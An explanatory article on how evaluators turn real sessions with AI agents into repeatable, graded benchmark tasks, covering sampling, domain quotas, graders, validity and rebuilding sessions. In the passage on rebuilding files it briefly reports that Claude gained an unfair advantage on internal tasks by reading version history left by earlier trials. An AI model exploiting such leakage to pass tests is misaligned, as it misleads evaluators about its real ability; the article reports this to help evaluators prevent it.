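# How open-ended use of AI agents is turned into benchmark tasks and graded

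## What an agent benchmark measures, and why open-ended use is hard to score

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools over many steps. It can open files, run code, search the web or change records in a database, then look at the result and continue. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with scoring rules, that evaluators use to compare agents. Developers use the scores to choose between models and to notice when a change has made a product worse. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) observes that much of the public discussion of AI progress also relies on such scores. These scores usually come from large suites of automatically graded tasks, but much of what people ask agents to do is poorly suited to that format.

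A shop manager might upload a spreadsheet of orders and ask, "Why did sales fall?" A competent colleague could do something useful with that, but an evaluator who wants to turn it into a benchmark task has no settled intention, fixed starting state or right answer to work from.

The manager never said which fall they meant. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, takes the similar request "analyze sales trends" and lists what an agent might need to ask before starting: which period, region or product line to cover; whether to compare with last quarter, last year or a forecast; and whether to look for strong products or diagnose a dip. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how such gaps affect scores. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks with checkable results, one complete and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Across 20,160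 runs, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with the complete instruction, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with no stated goal.

Scores of this kind partly measure how well an agent guesses what the evaluator intended, so the drop doesn't reflect incompetence alone. The experimenters scored every version against the same intended task, and an agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply. When they left out the constraints, agents still finished the work in 77.5% of runs, but the success rate was zero because every finished run broke one of the omitted rules.

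The starting state of a task can also change between tests. If someone corrects a row in the spreadsheet, two agents tested a week apart face different problems. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of realistic computer work, therefore requires that every run of a task start from the same state and that nothing in the task depend on real clocks or live services unless the evaluator simulates them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the information online keeps growing, so if an agent may search the web, results from the same test a year later are no longer comparable.

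An open-ended question may have no single right answer. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, which leaves far less open than the manager did. An auditing model rejected a third of the 4,946 runs as invalid. On a question about television news and political views, the remaining analyses differed even on the direction of the effect. Some analysts were told to look for a favourable result, which widened the spread, but the differences came from ordinary choices such as which variables to control for and how to pool the years. Human teams also reach different conclusions from the same data. In an earlier study that the paper describes, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players; 20 found significant evidence that they do and nine did not. The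 manager's question, "Why did sales fall?", specifies neither a hypothesis nor a quantity. A price rise, a lost customer and a late holiday may all have contributed, and two good analysts could reasonably emphasise different ones.

### The parts of an evaluation

The vocabulary here mostly follows Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A *task* is one benchmark item, consisting of an instruction, a starting environment and a scoring rule. A *suite* is the whole collection of tasks. A *trial* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Evaluators run several trials because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. The result depends on whether they count one success as enough or require every trial to succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, and the trials are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³) but in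 all three only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every tool call and its result. The *outcome* is the state of the environment and files when the trial ends. The two can disagree. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, which counts a messaging task as complete only when the intended message appears in the phone's message database. The distinction helps less with the sales question, because a saved report is an outcome but no database records whether its explanation is correct.

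A *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and limits. Xu and colleagues define the agent as model and harness together, and there is good reason to attach the score to the pair. When Huang and colleagues moved one DeepSeek model from a harness called OpenClaw to another called NullClaw, its average success on the incomplete instructions rose by 8.6 percentage points. The same move cost OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 8.1 points. A ranking of models in one harness may therefore not survive in another. (The infrastructure that runs the trials and records the results often goes by the name "evaluation harness", which is a different thing.)

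### Who or what does the grading

A *grader* is whatever assigns the score, and it can be a program, a model or a person. Many tasks use more than one.

A program can grade a task by comparing a string with the expected one, running software tests or querying a database for a reservation. If it always returns the same verdict on the same outcome, it is a *fixed check*. Such checks are fast, cheap and easy to debug, and Anthropic recommends them wherever the task allows. But they can reject valid answers that their designers did not foresee. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research results, one check rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. The same model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's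 policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, advises writing tests that check the result and allow any method. This removes one source of false failures, but it would hardly have helped with the flight booking, where the result itself was unexpected.

A *model judge* is a language model that grades an agent's work, an approach also called LLM-as-a-judge. It usually works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with levels, though it can also compare the work with a reference answer or pick the better of two reports. It can accept a sound explanation even if nobody anticipated the wording, as the sales question requires. It also has drawbacks, which a vague rubric makes worse: it may grade the same report differently the second time, it costs more than a script, and its grades mean little until the evaluator has compared them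 with those of human experts.

Evaluators calibrate model judges against human experts, but experts are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. Anthropic's test of a task is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. With the manager's question as typed, they might well disagree. Cost tends to push evaluators towards a substitute for experts. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, for grading by expert reviewers, but according to Kapoor and colleagues, its results commonly circulate in the form of GDPval-AA. That version uses the same tasks, but its results are a different measurement because a model does the grading.

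### When a score can mislead

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions a score must meet. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* holds when the score correctly indicates whether the agent solved the task.

The airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, has a flaw in task validity. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes these tasks too. Such an agent scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, without knowing any of the ticket rules. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair reported faults in real software, has a flaw in outcome validity.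 A set of tests decides whether a repair worked, but the tests miss some unusual cases, so a wrong repair can pass. Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

The sales task could easily have both faults. If the spreadsheet has a tab headed "Reasons for decline", an agent can copy its contents without analyzing the data. If the check looks for the word "price", a report will pass even if it concludes that price had nothing to do with the decline.

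A suite can avoid all this and still be mislabeled. If every task in a "business analysis" suite comes down to finding the largest fall in a column of numbers, a high score is good evidence of that skill but poor evidence of business analysis, even when every score is correct. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where what is being measured, such as a personality trait, cannot be observed directly.

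*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of this subject. It started with 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then recorded how each benchmark's subject was defined, how its tasks were chosen and scored, and how the scores were interpreted.

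Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a known answer was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3%, compared with 17.1% for model judges and 13.0% for human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The individual percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Neither limit does much to weaken the conclusion that the field mostly scores what is easy to match.

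Bean and colleagues studied what benchmark makers wrote. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the scores. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a bias benchmark would, but often they did not. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis divided scoring formats only into model-judged and all others, the effect of the concept disappeared. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, tracked scores on the reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on the other bias benchmarks. This may be because BBQ's questions also test reasoning. In one question,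 Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly.

These benchmarks all tested single exchanges rather than agents. But an agent suite that grades some tasks with fixed checks and others with a model judge could easily have the same problem, and readers could mistake differences between graders for differences in ability.

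### The trade between fidelity and scoring

The more closely a task follows the user's original request, the less of it a program can score. Three wordings of the invented sales request illustrate this.

| Instruction | What a program can check | What has gone from the request |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did sales fall?" | That a report exists and its figures match the spreadsheet | Nothing |
| "Which region accounts for most of the fall in revenue from the second quarter to the third?" | The name of the region | The choice of period, measure and breakdown, and any account of causes |
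| "Put third-quarter revenue minus second-quarter revenue in cell B2." | The number in the cell | All of the judgement |

When realism conflicts with scoring, benchmark makers mostly favour scoring, and some say so openly. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, aims for tasks that match real practice but accepts only those whose output can be graded by a deterministic check or an unambiguous rubric. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) includes a whole domain of tool use in its design but leaves it out of its numerical claims. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends making tasks as realistic as possible while keeping their objectives unambiguous.

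Turning open-ended use into benchmark tasks leaves out some kinds of work more than others. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions of software engineers using a coding agent. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a leading coding benchmark, but less than half of the engineers' messages. The rest asked the agent to explain code, plan, review, restructure or run things. The researchers provide a way to test explanations, using questions whose answers they can check against the code, but they consider it unclear how to check planning or code review automatically. A benchmark can therefore measure performance on coding tasks accurately but reveal little about the other help that programmers often ask for.

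Kapoor and colleagues argue for testing agents on a few long, real-world tasks and having people read the logs closely. In their first trial, an agent built a simple app and got it into Apple's App Store, at a cost of about $1,000. Such trials show what an agent can do, but they involve too few runs to rank agents reliably, and the researchers offer them as a complement to benchmarks.

Short of that, an evaluator can only choose which loss to accept. A model judge allows looser wording but makes errors of its own. If the evaluator plants a known cause in an artificial spreadsheet, the manager's question can stay exactly as typed and has a definite answer to check, but the data are no longer the manager's.

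The evaluator starts with *sessions*, each the record of one real user's exchange with an agent, including its files and tool calls. *DuMateBench* (2026), for instance, rebuilds its tasks from anonymised sessions on a commercial platform with millions of users. The evaluator samples sessions, divides them into *domains*, which are groups of tasks that ask for the same kind of work and allow the same kind of grading, and then turns single sessions into tasks that any agent can repeat. Each domain needs its own *ground truth*, meaning whatever the evaluator compares a result with, and some of that material has to stay hidden from the agents and their developers. Next, the evaluator divides the grading between fixed checks and a model judge, measures the judge's errors, and combines scores from work that has little in common. Finally, the evaluator looks for broken tasks and faulty grading,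 and finds out whether an agent that scores well also does well with real users.

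## Sampling real use and dividing it into domains

The worked numbers from here on come from an invented example. A software company has built an office assistant, an agent that works with people's files and calendars and uses the web. An evaluator at the company wants a suite of tasks that reflects what office staff ask of it. The evaluator recruits 60 testers, who use the assistant for their own work and produce 600 sessions. Spreadsheet analysis makes up 40% of the sessions, document drafting 30%, web research 20%, and changes to files and calendars 10%. The evaluator plans to make 200 tasks from the sessions, 50 in each of these four domains.

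Those percentages for office work depend on whom the evaluator recruited, what counted as one session and how the categories were defined.

### Where requests come from

An evaluator who watches testers can ask them what they wanted and whether the result was useful, but volunteers are rarely typical. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of their use. Roughly 30% of them had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The analysis also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. A call for testers would probably attract similar enthusiasts, and people who know someone is watching may withhold confidential or trivial requests.

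Deployment logs, the records that a working product keeps, are less artificial and far larger. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* sampled 1.2 million sessions with the company's office agent from three weeks of May 2026. The sessions came from more than 600,000 organisations, according to The Decoder. But only the operator has such logs, and they cover only that product's users. Software development is a small part of Cowork use because programmers mostly use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an evaluator with only the Cowork logs would badly underestimate how often people ask agents to program. Researchers may also leave out whole groups. The United Nations University (UNU) points out that a large study of ChatGPT use covered only consumer accounts and excluded under-18s and logged-out users. Logs also omit the requests people would have made if they had not given up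 on the product.

Anyone can collect requests that people post publicly. For *LiveAgentBench*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) gathered questions from short-video platforms and from sites such as Quora, Zhihu and Stack Overflow. They kept 1,112 that a simple search could not answer and that required at least one tool, and ended with 374 tasks in 104 everyday scenarios. Such a collection leaves out people who never post and most requests that make sense only alongside a private spreadsheet. Dropping the easy questions made the benchmark harder, but the mix no longer shows what people ask for most. Most of the questions were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them until each had one short answer, and they made up a question for any category that had none from users. They rebuilt a rewritten task if more than half of the abilities and settings it involved no longer matched the original, so the final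 tasks could still differ considerably from what users asked.

Complaints and bug reports show where agents go wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,487 Reddit posts about agents to build a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure. Posts can show how often people report a failure but not how often it happens, because few people post about tasks that went well and nobody reports a mistake they didn't notice. The paper also includes a study of 73 users to find out how common and how severe the failures were. All 73 were experienced with agents, so the study may miss problems that beginners have.

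Experts can invent tasks for work that does not yet appear in any log. Xu and colleagues note that this makes difficulty and requirements easy to control, though the tasks may lack some conditions of a real assignment. Benchmark makers tend to write tasks about work they know. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. The tasks fell overwhelmingly under computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital by their estimate but made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but made up 0.3%.

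Not all 43 benchmarks were invented by experts. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the usual preference for work that is easy to score. Experts can do better if they are recruited by occupation. GDPval has only 220 tasks, written by people from the professions concerned, but none of the other 42 benchmarks covered more domains or more skills.

Advertising is a poorer guide to real use than any of these. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) sorts 102 products marketed as AI agents by their advertised uses. The categories show what vendors lead buyers to expect, but buyers may then ask for very different things.

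An evaluator can mix sources as long as they record where each task came from. In the invented example, a bug report might well supply a useful task, but the evaluator can learn only from the 600 recorded sessions that a tenth of use concerns files and calendars.

### What counts as one request

Before drawing a sample, the evaluator has to define the population: whose use, of which product, over what period. The period matters because the mix of uses changes from day to day. In Anthropic's June data, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The mix also changes over months. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of conversations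 within three months. If the invented evaluator records the testers in the last week of a quarter, spreadsheets may well make up more of the recorded work than usual.

The shares also depend on the unit being counted. Claude Code splits one coding job into many smaller calls to the model, and the classifier behind the March figures labels each call as a separate task. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, faced the same problem when they built a benchmark from the logs of an OpenClaw deployment, so they grouped 450,766 calls into 110,170 sessions.

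If one tester asks for the same chart three times because the first two attempts failed, the evaluator should count one request and note the failures. If three testers each ask for such a chart, that is evidence that people often want it. The suite needs only one of these nearly identical tasks, but the evaluator should record how many testers asked before dropping the other two.

### From 110,170 sessions to 281 tasks

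*RealClawBench* is a useful case because Lv and colleagues published the count at every stage.

| Stage | Remaining | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 110,170 | |
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | Sessions in which the agent had no tools |
| Cleaned | 40,713 | Scheduled jobs, system templates, messages between agents |
| High quality | 6,995 | Requests of unsuitable length or unclear intent, secrets, duplicates, greetings |
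| Scorable | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions with no verifiable end state |
| Candidates | 414 | Sessions that did not become draft tasks |
| Released | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable, irreproducible or poor tasks |

About one in 271 of the sessions with tools became a task. Some sessions have to be discarded because nobody can rebuild their files (the subject of the next section), but filtering distorts the sample when it removes some kinds of work more often than others. Suppose that in the invented example a quality filter rejects half of the drafting sessions but only a tenth of the spreadsheet sessions, leaving 90 drafting sessions and 216 spreadsheet sessions. A random sample of these would contain 2.4 spreadsheet tasks for every drafting task, although the ratio in real use was 1.3.

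Evaluators can preserve each category's share of the sample by drawing it before filtering for quality, then replacing any unusable session with another from the same category. Lv and colleagues anchored their sample to the cleaned sessions for this reason, and guaranteed rare categories a minimum number. However, their published count places the 414 candidates after the scorable stage. Drawing the sample early also can't bring back the kinds of request that the filters removed within a category.

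To check how well the proportions had survived, the researchers compared the 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions by *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let P be a category's share of the sessions, Q its share of the tasks, and M the average of the two. Then, summing over all categories,

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The result is 0 bits if the shares are identical and 1 bit if the two collections have no category in common. Lv and colleagues computed 0.0294 bits for the type of task, 0.0232 for the number of user turns, 0.0448 for the tools available and 0.0233 for the number of tool calls.

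Even the maximum of 0.0448 bits can be a noticeable difference. The invented assistant's mix of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% lies 0.040 bits from an even split of 25% each, and few people would call those two mixes the same. The figure also depends on the categories. When the researchers sorted tasks and sessions by a different taxonomy to include other benchmarks, *RealClawBench* lay 0.146 bits from the sessions. SWE-bench lay much further away, at 0.615, and WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, reached the highest possible value, 1.000. The WebArena comparison is a little unfair, because the taxonomy covers OpenClaw requests and has no shared category for WebArena's tasks.

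The bigger problem is that the comparison covers only those four properties, and none of them records whether a request called for subjective or aesthetic judgement. Lv and colleagues removed tasks that did, because they wanted a program to score every task. The divergence can therefore stay low no matter how many of these tasks they removed.

In the invented example, suppose that 108 of the 180 drafting sessions ask for something persuasive or well phrased, and the other 72 ask for a document with specified sections. The evaluator drops the 108 and fills the drafting quota from the 72. Drafting keeps its planned share of the suite, so the divergence by task type doesn't increase, but no task in the domain now tests whether the agent writes well. The evaluator could reveal this loss by labelling the sessions that need subjective judgement before any filtering and publishing how many of them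 remain afterwards, which in this example would be none.

*RealClawBench* probably also under-represents difficult requests that the original agent failed to complete, because its scorable stage dropped failed sessions that had no verifiable end state.

All the sessions also came from employees of the one organisation that ran the deployment. Lv and colleagues repeated their procedure on 11,638 later sessions and got 34 more tasks. Their original 281 tasks lay 0.120 bits from the later sessions, closer than any other benchmark they compared. This is decent evidence that the mix of requests held fairly steady over time in one workforce, but it gives no reason to expect the same mix from accountants or teachers elsewhere.

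### Two other routes from requests to tasks

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) excluded far fewer requests. It drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, a commercial agent for scientists, and used the first message of each exactly as the user typed it, with any attached files. Model judges did all the grading, so a request didn't need a checkable answer to be included. The only exclusions were 22 sessions that at least one of the nine tested models refused.

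This rule gives every model the same 178 tasks, but it makes the benchmark's contents depend on the most cautious model. If a tenth model were added and refused half of the chemistry requests, the other nine would lose those tasks too. The benchmark already lacks requests near the limits of what vendors allow, so it doesn't measure how models differ in handling them. An evaluator who cares about such requests could keep them and count refusals as a separate result. *K-Bench* also omits what users asked for in their second and later messages, which the researchers discarded.

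Keeping requests intact reduces users' privacy. Brueckner and colleagues sent the messages and files to nine outside model providers without removing personal details. The platform's terms of service permit evaluation, but nobody notified the users individually. The tasks remain private, so no outside group can run a new model on them. Lv and colleagues instead removed or replaced private material, had people review every task, and released the result.

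In *MyPCBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) read 2,749 paraphrased requests from the Discord community of OpenClaw users instead of using logs. They dropped near-duplicates, requests that no simulated computer could carry out ("call my mom"), and requests that needed an app outside the 17 they had built. They rewrote the rest around one fictional person, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*, so that names, dates and accounts matched the simulated data. At least two of the researchers reviewed each of the 184 resulting tasks.

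Because those 184 tasks weren't drawn at random and include no duplicates, they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of request is. But they include requests that a log of developers' work probably wouldn't contain. In one, the agent has to work out from old orders what the user usually tips on food deliveries. That variety may be more useful than accurate proportions to an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can handle personal data at all.

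### Drawing the lines between domains

The evaluator labels each session with the person's intention (what they wanted to achieve) and the deliverable (what they would take away). A manager who asks why sales fell wants to find a cause, and might take away a paragraph or a set of slides. The evaluator needs both labels because neither determines the other. Anthropic's June report sorts conversations in its chat and Cowork products into more than 30 kinds of output, most often explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Plans and strategies are a single kind, which includes both content strategies and workout schedules. Of these, 44% were for work and 49% were personal.

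Thirty labels are too many for a suite of 200 tasks, so the evaluator merges labels when the same sort of evidence would show that the work is done. Xu and colleagues observe that this evidence depends on what the agent works on. For an office document it is the delivered file, including its structure and calculations, while in customer service it is the state of the company's records. In the invented example, moving a meeting and renaming a folder go in one group because a program can check the calendar or the disk afterwards, and a cover letter and a project report go in another because someone has to read them.

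Sorting tasks by subject can separate tasks with similar scores and miss larger differences. The tasks in *K-Bench* come from the life sciences (59), clinical and health work (59), physical sciences, engineering and computing (43), and chemistry, drugs and materials (17). Average scores in these four fields differed by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Scores varied much more with the number of attached files, from an average of 6.36 for tasks with no files to 5.39 for those with four or more, though tasks with many files may also be harder for other reasons.

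Published taxonomies of use can save some of this work. For *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with the request categories of the Anthropic Economic Index, kept those that leave an agent several reasonable ways to proceed, and grouped them into 17 domains with 86 subdomains. They then wrote one task for each subdomain, using a language model for the first drafts. The domains therefore come from real use, but the tasks are invented, and a rare kind of request gets as many tasks as a common one. This suits their purpose of describing how agents behave, but would be less suitable for estimating everyday performance.

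Other lists fit less easily. O\*NET, which Wang and colleagues used, describes occupations, but people also ask agents for work outside their own. Managers made up 23% of the respondents in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The Cowork analysis has 20 categories of work, made for an agent much like the invented agent. The Decoder reports that two of them, business operations and text-based work, cover about half of all sessions. Categories this broad are fine for describing a market, but one could contain both a checklist and a slide deck, which need different grading.

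Two people should label the sessions independently, because a category that seems obvious to its author may not be obvious to anyone else. Their raw rate of agreement flatters them, since with a few large categories they will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two labellers in the invented example both use the four domains in the proportions 40:30:20:10, they will agree by chance on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of sessions. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.80.

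Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people who labelled the topics of 149 conversations in the ChatGPT study reached a kappa of only 0.46. A model then labelled the study's messages, but people disagreed too much about the right labels to provide a firm standard for checking it. Wang and colleagues reported higher agreement using O\*NET. On a sample of 90 tasks, two annotators and the labelling model reached agreement rates of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. Unlike kappa, these rates are not corrected for chance.

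The evaluator should read the disagreements one by one. Labellers may repeatedly disagree about requests such as "find three suppliers and put their prices in a table", which could be web research or spreadsheet analysis. A workable rule is to assign each session to the domain whose kind of check would decide whether the result is right. Here the prices have to be accurate, so the session goes to web research.

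### Setting quotas for rare domains

If the invented evaluator drew 200 tasks in proportion to use, the suite would have 80 spreadsheet tasks, 60 drafting tasks, 40 research tasks and 20 file and calendar tasks. For an agent that passes half the tasks in a domain, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of tasks in that domain. Drawing 50 tasks from each domain instead would lower the standard error for file and calendar tasks from about 11.2 percentage points to 7.1, while raising it for spreadsheet tasks only from 5.6 to 7.1. A plain average over the suite would then no longer reflect real use, so the evaluator would have to weight each domain's score by its share of use.

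Without generous quotas, some categories in a benchmark have too few tasks for reliable comparisons. Even with a guaranteed minimum, several of the 31 subtasks in *RealClawBench* have between two and five tasks, and Lv and colleagues advise using them only for diagnosis. In *MyPCBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved nine of the 11 tasks that required it to infer a habit (82%) and seven of the 13 that required it to look up a single stored fact (54%). With so few tasks, the gap could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that the model is better at inference than at looking things up.

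Filling a quota also requires enough recorded sessions. The hypothetical evaluator recorded only 60 file and calendar sessions, so getting 50 tasks from them would require five out of six to survive every later step. *K-Bench* kept 89% of its sessions, but it rebuilt nothing and wrote no checking programs. If losses were close to those in *RealClawBench*, the domain would have no tasks left.

The 60 sessions may also come from very few people. If four testers with crowded calendars produced most of them, the domain would largely measure how well an agent handles those four calendars. The evaluator can limit how many tasks come from any one tester and recruit more people who often make such changes. The extra sessions can fill the quota, but they must not count toward the estimate that files and calendars make up 10% of use, because the evaluator sought them out.

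## Making a repeatable task from a single session

Before a recorded session can serve as a task, the evaluator has to restore everything to how it was when the user made the request, because the agent has already produced an answer and may have changed the user's files. *DuMateBench* sets out a procedure for this, which the invented evaluator can follow on one spreadsheet session.

In that session, a tester who manages a few shops uploads a workbook of orders and asks the assistant to put the dates into one format. The assistant saves a corrected copy, orders-clean.xlsx. She then asks, "Why did sales fall?" The assistant compares September with August and saves a three-page report in which it attributes the fall to the loss of the Leeds shop. She says she meant the third quarter compared with the second, and that the assistant should ignore Leeds because it closed in August. The assistant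 deletes the Leeds rows from the workbook and writes a second report. She asks for a single page for her boss, gets it and is satisfied.

### Rebuilding the moment of the request

The evaluator starts by choosing a target request. *DuMateBench* used a language model to help with this and treated later messages as part of the same request if they refined the same aim. The manager made two requests, one about dates and one about sales. The evaluator picks the sales request, which covers three of her messages, and cuts the record immediately before the first of them, so the corrected workbook from before the cut stays.

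The evaluator then merges the three messages into one instruction that makes sense on its own.

| | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Before | "Why did sales fall?" |
| After | "Using orders-clean.xlsx, explain why sales fell from the second quarter to the third. Leave out the Leeds shop, which closed in August. Keep it to one page that I can give to my boss." |

The merged version should keep the user's aim, deliverables, files and constraints, and add nothing that came only from the agent's response. Suppose the agent saved the page as a Word document, though the manager never asked for Word. Requiring that format would fail agents for something she didn't care about. Lv and colleagues also forbid rewriters to change the task's category or add hints about the solution, such as "Check whether the July price rise mattered." Rewriting can also make a request too neat. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026),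 which covers coding, web, office and security work, avoids wording its tasks like tidy issue titles or textbook exercises.

Next, the evaluator restores the files as they were at the cut. The assistant later overwrote orders-clean.xlsx, so the evaluator needs the earlier version, which still has the Leeds rows. *DuMateBench* discards a task if an essential file can't be recovered.

Everything the assistant produced after the cut must be removed too. The two reports and the final page would give the answer away, and so would the trimmed workbook, in which part of the work is already done. Answers can also leak through earlier trials or the grading material. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials, so each trial needs a fresh copy of the files. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* adds the grading material to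 the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished.

Finally, people compare the rebuilt task with the original session. Reviewers for *DuMateBench* checked that the instruction was faithful, that the files were complete and consistent enough to solve the task, that nothing revealed the original solution, and that no private or unsafe material remained. They repaired a faulty task if they could do so without changing what the user had asked for, and otherwise dropped it.

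That review takes a lot of labor, and some benchmark makers automate most of the work. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned the sessions of an AI startup's employees into 5,291 candidate requests and ended with 852 tasks, 120 of which people audited. Four models ranked in broadly the same order on the full set as on the audited tasks. This is some evidence that the automated process works, but the models' scores were far enough apart that their order could have stayed the same even if a fair number of tasks were broken.

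### Three ways to handle the conversation

Merging is one of three common ways to handle a session in which the user sent more than one message. The three methods would turn the manager's session into very different tasks.

| Design | What the agent receives | What the design destroys |
|---|---|---|
| First message only | The request to correct the dates | Every later request and clarification |
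| Merged turns | The full sales instruction | The need to ask questions or recover from a bad draft |
| Simulated user | "Why did sales fall?", then replies from a model | The real person's behaviour, and identical information in every trial |

*K-Bench* kept only the first message of each session, which avoided any risk of distorting the user's words by rewriting them. But this rule would leave out the manager's sales question, because she didn't ask it first. Even if she had, the agent and the model judge would both have had to guess which period she meant. An evaluator could show the judge her later messages, but then the agent would lose marks for ignoring instructions it never received.

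Tasks with short first messages may look easier than they are. All nine models in *K-Bench* scored lower on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest quarter, which had a median length of 96 bytes, or about one sentence. Long requests usually involve more work, which may explain most of the difference. But a judge also has fewer requirements to check when the request is short.

Merging the manager's messages into one instruction keeps her requirements but changes when the agent learns them. She mentioned Leeds only because she had seen a bad draft. An agent given the merged instruction has all the requirements from the start, so it can't make the same mistake, and its score won't show whether it would have asked which quarter she meant.

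A later message can also contain part of the answer. *DuMateBench*'s leakage rule covers the original agent's responses, files and tool results, while the user's later messages go into the instruction by design. If the manager had replied, "No, it was the July price rise," a faithful merge would reveal the answer. The evaluator should merge the messages in which the manager states what she wants and leave out anything the agent was supposed to find for itself.

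In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces and gave them to 15 models, either all at once as a list or one at a time through a simulated user. With the list, the models kept 95.1% of their performance on the original instructions. When the pieces arrived one by one, performance fell by 39% on average. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it even after receiving more information. Merging a session's messages into one instruction is much like giving the model the list, so it would hide nearly all of this loss.

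Those models are now old, and training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% and recovered between 75% and 100% of it with a training method. But newer models still do worse when users change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% from the single-message level, with particularly large drops on search and software tasks. Two agents with the same score on merged instructions could therefore perform quite differently in conversation.

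A simulated user can restore conversation to a repeatable task. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a goal that the agent can't see. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a harder job, in which an agent has to build a customer-service agent for a simulated client. Some requirements appear only in the client's prompt, which contains just the facts the client may discuss, so researchers can count the requirements an agent discovered by asking. The agents tested asked the client almost no questions.

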